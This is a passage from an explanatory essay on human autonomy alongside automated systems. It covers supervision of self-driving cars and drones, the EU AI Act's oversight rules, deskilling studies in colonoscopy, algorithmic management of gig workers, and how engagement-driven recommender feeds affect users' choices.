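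A robotaxi passenger has no duty to supervise the car. Like the woman with a chauffeur, the passenger chooses the destination and leaves the driving to another. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Nobody will blame the passenger for being too bored to notice the car's mistake, as they might blame a Level 2 driver.

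A robotaxi may still have a human supervisor, since robotaxi companies employ staff who can advise a car when it encounters something its software cannot interpret, such as a blocked street. These employees have the problem that Bainbridge describes, and they may also have to assess the car's situation remotely.

### Drone traffic and work worth doing

Air traffic controllers could face a similar problem if drones fill the skies above cities, since nobody could guide thousands of them individually. In *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (2021), from the *Frontiers* collection, Jonas Lundberg, Mattias Arvola and Karljohan Lundin Palmerius worked through the design of an automated system for managing this traffic. They used the Joint Control Framework, which places each piece of work on a scale from physical details, through plans and functions, up to goals and people's understanding of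 the situation. They then plotted who does what from minute to minute to show when a person moves from one level to another.

Lundberg and colleagues argue that a controller's autonomy at a lower level can prevent autonomy at a higher one, and vice versa. For example, a controller who steers each drone around a fire by hand may have no time to decide whether to close the whole district. If the software does the steering, the controller has time to think about the district, but may be unable to get one ambulance drone through quickly because the software has already fixed its route.

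Automating everything that engineers can automate might be most efficient, but it might leave people with work that isn't worth doing. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade off the technical opportunities for automation against what people find meaningful in their work. They designed and simulated a future system, so they could not measure how satisfied its controllers would be. The operators who switched Bainbridge's plant to manual at night are a small piece of evidence that people will give up some efficiency for more interesting work.

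The trade-off also depends on who could be hurt. A controller may enjoy guiding drones by hand, but a crash could injure people below. If a machine is much safer, an employer has better reason to find the controller other worthwhile tasks than to leave the dangerous ones to people.

### Meaningful human control

If supervisors can have authority without much power, having a human in or on the loop is not enough to show that people control a machine. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their test, which draws on theories of moral responsibility, has two conditions.

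- Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons call for different behaviour, the system should behave differently.
- Tracing requires at least one person, among those who designed or use the system, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

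The Tempe car failed the first condition. Everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but the software did not respond properly to one who was crossing in an unexpected place. The second condition is harder to assess. The engineers understood the software's one-second delay but were not in the car. The supervisor, who was in the car, had accepted responsibility for it but may not have realized how badly she would do at watching a machine that usually worked. Unless someone at Uber understood both the software and the limits of its supervisors, the car failed the second condition too.

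An ordinary Level 2 car could have the same weakness. Its owner may have signed a page accepting responsibility without understanding when the system fails. Better training would help with tracing, and so would a name that does not suggest the car can drive itself. Neither would improve tracking if the software can't recognise a stationary fire engine.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine as it runs. A robotaxi could meet both with no supervisor on board if it reliably responded to the reasons that matter on the road and people at its company understood it and took responsibility for it. This is an advantage of the theory, since people are bad at constant watching. But the theory does not settle whose reasons a car should respond to when they conflict. A passenger late for a flight wants the car to go faster than a parent on the pavement does, and the car can't track both.

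The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Many campaigners and governments want a treaty requiring such control. The US Department of Defense instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves more room to decide what is appropriate. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, an officer who approves each strike within seconds, knowing only what the screen shows, may have no meaningful control. Their account also requires the weapon to respond to reasons to hold fire, such as a soldier's surrender or the arrival of a school bus. An old-fashioned landmine responds to none of these reasons, although it has almost no machine autonomy.

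### Article 14

The EU has made human oversight a legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

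- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it, except in some police and border work.

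These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, or to military systems.

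The list covers several of the problems that Bainbridge describes and, unusually for a law, mentions automation bias by name. But people who are aware of a bias can still have it, just as someone who knows that people stop paying attention after half an hour can still stop paying attention. The Article also has no test of whether oversight works, such as how many of a system's mistakes its supervisors must catch.

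### Blame without power

Critics worry that a duty to supervise can leave a person with the blame but little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with limited control can absorb the blame for a crash and so protect the company and its technology. The outcome in Tempe fits this description fairly well, although the supervisor had more power to prevent the crash than Elish's phrase might suggest.

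Ben Green adds in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight can then make a bad system look acceptable. A welfare office might buy software that wrongly cuts off benefits and answer every complaint by saying that an official approved the decision, even if that official had ninety seconds for each case.

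Defenders of Article 14 can reply that its duties fall mainly on the company that builds the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer who gives an official ninety seconds and no real power to disagree would therefore break the law, and the official could point to this if blamed. Removing the supervisor would also leave people with nobody to appeal to when the machine is wrong about them.

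This is a good answer to the charge that the law creates scapegoats. It is weaker against Green's argument, because an employer can provide training, authority and plenty of time and still have supervisors who miss most of the mistakes. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it, before they adopt it. For a slow decision, such as one about benefits, an agency could plant known errors among real cases and count how many its officials catch. A car maker could run a similar test in a simulator. If the supervisors mostly failed, the maker would have to improve the car until it no longer needed them, or leave more of the driving to people.

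## Judgement at work: clinicians advised by software, workers directed by it

A doctor who uses decision-support software still makes the decision. The software estimates a patient's risk, recommends a drug or marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and the doctor can ignore it. On a ride platform, software decides which driver to offer each trip and records each driver's performance. This is closer to giving orders than advice, so the same degree of machine autonomy can affect drivers and doctors very differently.

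### Advice that fits the doctor's values

*Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* (Hendriks and colleagues, 2021) argues that software should enable doctors to decide in accordance with their professional goals and values and those of the patient. It also argues that nobody is free from influence. Decision-support software exists to change what doctors do, so it would always reduce their autonomy if autonomy meant freedom from influence. When software persuades a doctor to switch to a drug with fewer side effects, and she and the patient both care about those side effects, the advice has changed her decision without making her less autonomous.

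On this account, giving doctors the last word is not enough to protect their autonomy. In a 1982 experiment, most doctors preferred surgery to radiation when they read that 90% of patients survived surgery, but only half did when they read that 10% died. The two figures mean the same thing, and the two groups presumably had similar professional values, so the wording must have led at least one group to choose against those values. Recommendations can also provoke reactance, and a doctor may then reject good advice to keep a sense of control. Software that filters data to highlight whatever helps to stabilise a patient may delay the decision to stop treatment and relieve suffering instead.

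Hendriks and colleagues therefore want the software to take account of values. It might follow the care team's conversations, point out where people disagree about what matters, and raise objections when everyone has settled on a plan too quickly. A simpler version would not start a resuscitation protocol by default for a patient who had asked not to be resuscitated, although staff could still start it. Some of the researchers worked at Philips, which sells hospital equipment. The group offers the idea as a direction for research, not as a tested system.

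The account is less convincing when the doctor cannot tell why the software recommends something. Suppose it advises against a second operation, and she agrees because it has usually been right. The advice may happen to suit the patient, but she would have followed it just as readily if the software's makers had designed it to free up beds.

Gerdes argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation of a model can help provide the explanation that autonomy requires. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, without knowing exactly how. This argument is good when everyone agrees on the aim, such as finding tumours, but weaker when the aim is in question. A doctor cannot learn from a trial that found fewer deaths within thirty days whether a particular patient would accept a month on a ventilator for a small chance of going home.

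Often clinicians can't ask the patient what matters to them. Suppose a retired singer arrives unconscious in intensive care. She would accept a somewhat higher risk of death to protect her voice, but her records don't include this. Software that followed the staff's conversations would pick up only their guesses about her, and might turn those into a confident recommendation. Like the cooking robot whose model left out religion, it would lack information about what matters to the person. A doctor can get that information by phoning the singer's daughter, if there is time.

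If there isn't, the doctor may follow her professional values and still damage the singer's voice. By Hendriks and colleagues' proposed standard, the decision failed to respect the doctor's autonomy because it did not serve the patient's values. It seems more natural to say that the doctor was autonomous and the patient was not.

### Whose discretion, and at whose cost

Such a decision involves three parties: the doctor, the patient, and the software with the people behind it. Hendriks and colleagues describe the doctor's autonomy as a "gatekeeper" for other human values, so they want to protect it largely for the patient's sake. The patient has a more direct claim to autonomy than the doctor because the decision is about her own body, and she may refuse treatment for reasons that her doctor thinks foolish.

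Protecting the doctor's discretion can harm the patient. A doctor who has seen forty pointless warnings about drug interactions may dismiss the forty-first even though it is correct. If the software made her type a reason before dismissing a warning, she would lose a little freedom, but the patient might avoid a serious reaction.

Restricting doctors' discretion can also harm patients. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who requests opioids might be addicted to them. It searches the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than the system advises may get a reputation as overprescribers and risk losing their licence or even being prosecuted. A doctor may know that a patient bought painkillers for a sick dog, which the software does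 not take into account. Her discretion is then valuable to the patient, but the risk to herself gives her a strong reason to act on a score she believes is wrong.

### Autonomy within a field of skill

Buijsman and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens to the doctor. Because people can lose autonomy in one field and keep it everywhere else, the researchers examine autonomy within a field of skill. A person has this autonomy when they can make informed judgements in the field (competence) and hold values about it that are their own (authenticity).

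Decision support can damage competence immediately, because it usually gives no sign that it is failing. Staff who run an MRI scanner, by contrast, can see that a patient isn't holding their breath and pause the scan. A doctor who knows that an AI system is right 95% of the time cannot tell whether the present case is one of the 5% it gets wrong, and so does not know when to stop relying on it and think the case through. Explanations have not solved this problem, since users in tests of popular explanation techniques did not get better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

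Competence can also fade over the years, as Bainbridge warned about operators who only watch. Doctors may lose confidence as well as skill. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors became less confident in their ability to diagnose after relying on AI, and a doctor who doubts her own judgement is less likely to overrule a machine.

Damage to authenticity is harder to notice. In one experiment, people wrote about whether social media was good for society, with help from a writing assistant that its designers had biased towards one side. Their posts tended to reflect the bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues think a change of values can be authentic only if the person can become aware of it, a condition close to Christman's. They also cite an experiment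 in which people classified medical images with biased help and kept making more errors after the help was removed.

These experiments were too short to show whether a doctor's values drift over years of using a system. A bad habit in reading images may not be a change of values either. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that people misjudge when to rely on AI.

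Buijsman and colleagues propose four remedies:

- **Warnings.** The system could alert the doctor when a case is unlike those it learned from, or show her evidence against its conclusion. NarxCare, for instance, could flag prescriptions from vets.
- **Separate roles.** In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. The new arrangement saved work and detected more cancers.
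- **Practice.** Doctors could regularly do the task without help, much as pilots keep up their training.
- **Friction and adaptation.** A deliberate interruption could prompt people to reflect on what they value, and systems could adapt to users whose values differ from those built into them.

Buijsman and colleagues prefer separate roles where possible, because people do badly when their main job is to correct a machine. The screening design keeps one radiologist in practice but removes the other. The case for warnings and extra practice is less certain, and they acknowledge that research has yet to test whether these work. Friction would also need careful timing, since a doctor in an emergency cannot stop to examine her values.

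Some skills may not be worth the effort of saving. Few people mind that calculators have weakened their mental arithmetic, and calculators hardly ever make mistakes. But a doctor who can no longer read a scan unaided depends on software that does make mistakes.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that these systems raised the share of examinations that detected an adenoma by about 8 percentage points.

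Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors' exposure to AI affected the colonoscopies they performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, after which the date of each examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

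Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could have been small or very large. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), but these growths were too rare for a firm conclusion.

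The study was not randomised and did not include similar centres working without AI over the same months, so some other change between autumn and winter may have contributed to the decline in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more often male, which would tend to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. They could not adjust fully for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

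They told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates, and took this to mean that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. Chance would produce a similar pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will often do less well in the next three.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing growths marked on the screen might search less carefully on a day without the marks, but start searching carefully again once the system is permanently removed.

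A later study fits this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

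| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with its help, but it is unclear whether they learned anything from it, because their detection rate after it was removed was not significantly higher than their initial rate. Three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction.

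Pedersen and colleagues point out another difference between the two studies: the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. They suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI system more than one whose doctors use it most days and occasionally have to work without it.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in what they detected without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, though Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence so far suggests a change of habit more than a lasting loss of skill, but it comes from a few dozen doctors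 doing one procedure.

### Trained doctors and bad advice

A doctor who keeps all her skills may still follow bad advice. In a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had at least 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its answers. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73% on average, against 85% for doctors whose recommendations contained no deliberate errors.

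Everyone in the trial worked with AI, so part of the gap may come from having no good advice in three cases rather than from being misled. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects. The result still counts against the hope that people who know about automation bias will resist it, which the EU's AI Act partly relies on.

### Software that assigns, times and rates

In algorithmic management, software does work that a supervisor would otherwise do, such as assigning tasks, timing them and judging the results. A driver on a ride platform, for example, can work for months without speaking to a manager. When a passenger requests a ride, the software typically selects a nearby driver and sends an offer, which the driver has a few seconds to accept. The app then suggests a route and tracks the car, and the passenger rates the driver out of five stars at the end. The platform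 can use these ratings, along with records of how often the driver declines or cancels trips, to decide who gets offers and who loses access to the app.

Unlike most employees, drivers can also turn down trips and choose when to log on. The value of this freedom depends on what they know about a trip and what happens if they refuse it. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber drivers' online forums and interviewed seven drivers for a 2016 article. The app did not show a trip's destination until the driver accepted, so drivers had to decide without knowing whether the trip was worth taking. Those who declined too many risked losing access to the app. Uber has since begun to show destinations in advance in many places, so hiding them was the company's choice, not a technical requirement.

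*Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2019), by Alex Wood, Mark Graham and colleagues, reports similar findings among people who do online work, such as data entry, for distant clients. It draws on interviews with 107 workers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and a survey of 679. Most could decide how to do their tasks and in what order. But their ratings strongly affected whether they got more work, and many worked long or unsocial hours.

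These workers have a lot of discretion over details. A questionnaire that asked only about methods and schedules would make them look more autonomous than many office staff, even if they feel unable to turn down a client at midnight. Ratings also make it harder to leave a platform. A driver with five years of excellent reviews usually cannot take them to a rival, and so has less opportunity to work elsewhere than someone with a reference from an employer. This is a conflict over lasting ability, even though the driver has lost no skill.

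### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

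The word "solely" is a weakness, since a company could have an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. Courts can examine whether the employee had a real say in the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so in the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court was not persuaded that their role had been more than symbolic. The drivers had to go through years of litigation to get that ruling, which few people can do over a lost account.

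The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is more specific. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and for some serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons. If workers ask for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the competence and authority to override it, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. Without that protection, an overseer who feared dismissal would be in much the same position as the doctor who disagrees with NarxCare.

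Most of these rules also protect self-employed workers, but they cover only digital labour platforms. A warehouse worker whose employer uses software to set her pace has to rely on the GDPR and national law. Human review also comes after a decision has been made, so it can restore a driver's account but gives the driver no say in how the software allocates trips.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a state does so, its drivers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform, although Article 22 already applies to them. Some countries already had their own rules. Spain, for example, has required companies since 2021 to tell workers' representatives how algorithms that affect working conditions operate.

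### Robots that workers would accept

Retzer and Niessen (2026), in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, asked 20 people in Germany how they would want to work with a robot. Five worked in hospitality, five in manufacturing and ten in care.

The workers disagreed widely about how much a robot should decide. One manufacturing worker said, "The more autonomous, the better." Some care workers wanted the robot to do nothing without an order, and one would let it think for itself as long as "when I say something, he has to listen". They agreed more about what should happen once a person had chosen the task. People in manufacturing and care would mostly let the robot carry it out within limits and report only if asked, which is about level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In Bradshaw's terms, they were more willing to accept a self-sufficient robot than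 a self-directed one.

People in manufacturing and care also worried about losing their skills. The right to refuse to work with a robot came up in the care interviews. Others suggested giving a robot more freedom as they came to trust it. Retzer and Niessen conclude that workers should help decide how autonomous a robot is.

None of the 20 workers had relevant experience with robots, so their answers were expectations that might change with use. The interviews were also about robots that help workers, not software that manages them. Still, many of the workers wanted to choose the tasks themselves and have the machine carry them out. A ride platform roughly reverses these roles, with software assigning the trips and drivers carrying them out.

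### The doctor and the driver compared

| | Doctor with decision support | Driver on a ride platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the system | Usually the hospital, sometimes with doctors' advice | The platform |
| Who can refuse it | The doctor can usually reject the advice | The driver can decline a trip or leave, but may lose income |
| Whose goals it serves | Mainly the patient's health, which the doctor also wants, along with the hospital's budget | Mainly the platform's income and the passenger's convenience |

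The third difference probably matters most. If decision support recommends the wrong drug, the doctor, the patient and the manufacturer all want to know, and all would benefit from better software. But when a platform's software sends a driver across town for a badly paid trip, it may be working exactly as its owner intends. More accurate predictions would not settle the dispute between driver and platform, and might even help the platform find the lowest fare each driver will accept.

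The doctor's position is not secure, however. With NarxCare, doctors still make the final decision, but it is dangerous for them to go against the software. This puts them closer to the position of the driver, who can decline any single trip but can't decline too many. A hospital could create the same pressure by ranking its doctors on how often they follow the software.

Most of the remedies Buijsman and colleagues propose assume that people will do better if they stay in practice and can see when the machine is wrong. These remedies suit a doctor who is free to act on what she sees. But a driver directed by a platform's software may already understand it and need no practice at driving. He would benefit instead from the power to refuse its instructions without a penalty, to take his ratings elsewhere, or to bargain with the platform over the rules.

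## Influence on choice: feeds and recommendations

Viewers of a video site choose every video themselves. Unlike drivers on a ride platform, they get no instructions from the software, and nobody penalises them for skipping a suggested video or closing the app. Any conflict is over how they come to choose, since the site shows them only a few of its millions of videos and uses their choices to select the next few.

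A recommender system, the software that chooses what a feed shows, works in a loop. It shows a viewer some videos, records which ones she opens and how long she watches, and updates its estimate of what she will watch next. Suppose it shows her 50 cookery videos and 50 true-crime videos, and she opens 5 of the cookery videos and 8 of the crime videos. If it then shows her 20 cookery videos and 80 crime videos, and she opens each kind at the same rate as before, she will open 2 cookery videos and about 13 crime videos. Crime has gone from 62% to 87% of what she opens, although her tastes have not changed. A system that did not correct for what it had offered her would treat this as a large increase in her interest in crime.

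The order of the items can have a similar effect. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky, and reports that users liked and reposted items much more often when they appeared near the top. The best items may already have been near the top, but a system that learns from likes could partly be learning from its own ranking. Users may not notice any of this. In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) warn that people may come to believe that a system is showing them every option there is.

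### Software with a different goal

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) treats a recommender system as an agent whose reward depends on what its user does. The system's goal might be to get as many clicks as possible. This can suit the user. If the first result for a pancake recipe search is a good recipe, the user finds what they wanted and the system gets a click. Their interests diverge if a misleading headline gets more clicks than a good recipe.

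According to AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020), a summary of this work, the analysis separates four types of interaction. On a video site, they might look like this:

- Trading: a viewer tells the site her interests in return for better suggestions.
- Nudging: the site puts one video at the top but leaves the others easy to find.
- Coercion: the viewer has to sit through an advertisement before her video starts.
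- Deception: the preview picture promises a scene that is not in the video.

An honest preview picture would end the deception but would not let the viewer skip the advertisement.

Burr and colleagues also warn about positive feedback. Recommender systems often show people more of whatever they have been watching, which can strengthen a habit they would like to break. Some negative feedback might help, like that of a thermostat, which heats a room less as the room gets warmer. For example, a site could recommend fewer gambling videos the longer somebody watched them.

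### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could make them worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

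- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- W is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time one item takes
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The average length of a visit and its average benefit to the reflective self are then:

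items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the reflective self is interested. The second covers the time after that, when only impulse keeps the user on the app. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app.

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the items become more moreish.

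| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.9, a visit would last 14 items and leave the user 4 worse off, so he stays away. A platform that tried to make visits as long as possible would stop at about 0.833, where he gets no benefit. Its data would show engagement rising steadily until he suddenly quit.

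A longer visit can also be a good sign. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.889, the user again views nine items, but the benefit is 9. The platform cannot tell from the length of the two visits which one benefited the user nine times as much. Moreish items can also be good for the user. If the more moreish items at p = 0.5 had a higher average value, 2.4, the benefit would be 6, which is more than the user gets from items with no pull.

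The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, much as Frankfurt's theory of autonomy does. But the reflective self can be too strict. A man who resolves never to waste an evening might be happier if he sometimes did. The model also assumes that users correctly predict whether a visit will be worthwhile, but people who keep opening an app they regret using apparently do not. It shows how a well-meaning platform could harm its users, but not how often this happens.

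### What people click on and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's feed gives people what they say they want. For each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

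The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. People liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor measure of whether they wanted the political content.

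Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten that the person most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Showing people the tweets they say they want may therefore mean they hear less from those who disagree with them, although a larger pool of tweets might have included more polite opponents.

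More recent studies have also looked at the gap between what people value and what they click on. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When participants put together a feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources than those in a feed designed for engagement, and they found their own feed more satisfying. The researchers deliberately left out people without this gap, so the study does not show how common it is.

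*Compass* (2026) tested a feed that people could steer by reflecting on what they wanted to see. About 49% of what its users saw matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20% for people with an ordinary feed. Users of the steerable feed did not see significantly less of what they had asked to avoid. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but these differences were not statistically significant.

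A feed can instead promote what somebody else thinks is good for its users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer, for six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the 9,386 participants kept their normal feeds, and the rest got one of five new rankings, which favoured things like constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly fewer good experiences on the sites.

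The participants had consented to the experiment, but the researchers decided what the new rankings should favour. A company that did the same without asking would be making a political judgement for its users, even if the judgement was sensible. The small effect suggests that feeds influence political feelings less than critics often assume, though the experiment could not change what people saw on their phones. Milli and colleagues cite research which found that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. The viewer whose recommendations led her to bigoted videos may therefore be less typical than she seems.

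### Features that make YouTube users feel less in control

Sankaran and colleagues found that social media scored lowest for perceived autonomy among eight everyday applications, but they treated each application as a whole. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues asked 120 American users of YouTube's mobile app which three things made them feel most in control of their time on the app, and which three made them feel least in control. The table lists the nine features users mentioned most.

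| Feature | Mentions | Share of mentions that said "less in control" |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Play controls | 24 | 12% |
| Watch history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |

Playlists and autoplay both start the next video without a tap, but a playlist contains videos the viewer chose beforehand, and it ends. Users described the end of a playlist as a good place to stop.

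More accurate recommendations would solve only part of the problem. In all 42 comments about irrelevant recommendations, users said that these reduced their control because they had to scroll past them. In 53% of the 45 comments about relevant recommendations, users said that these reduced their control too. Some users liked being shown things they enjoyed, while others kept watching "just one more". One user hid tempting videos by telling YouTube, untruthfully, that they were "Not interested".

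In separate sessions with 13 people, Lukoff and colleagues found that users wanted more control when they had come for something specific, such as a recipe. When they only wanted to relax, they were happy to leave control to the app. An app that always asked users to plan their viewing would needlessly annoy some of them.

People may also blame the app for their own lapses. In the survey, users cited their own willpower in 28 answers as a reason for feeling in control, but in only one as a reason for feeling less in control.

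### More than anyone could search

Sites have to filter what they show, and defenders of recommender systems can argue that filtering helps people find things they would never have searched for. Without a recommendation, a teenager in a small town might never hear of Mongolian throat singing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than bestseller lists did, although some gained much more than others.

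This is a good argument against abolishing recommendations, especially since every alternative to a personalised ranking also favours something. A bestseller list favours what is already popular, and a newest-first feed favours people who post all day. But it does not show that a site has to choose videos by how long they keep people watching. The same catalogue could have a search box, subscriptions and recommendations that users can adjust, and the teenager would still find the throat singing.

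### What makes influence manipulative

Many critics call feeds manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what affected them.

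The definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. A friend who persuades someone to stop smoking gives reasons that the smoker can consider. A robber coerces a victim by leaving only one sensible option. Nudging, which means changing how options are presented to influence people's choices, is only sometimes manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept nutrition labels, which help people think. They consider putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias that customers do not notice, but they say the benefits might justify it.

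Online services can find weaknesses that a cafeteria could not. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents claiming that the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. On this account, a company would be manipulating a girl if it used such detection to sell her diet pills at one of those moments without her knowing why she saw the advertisement.

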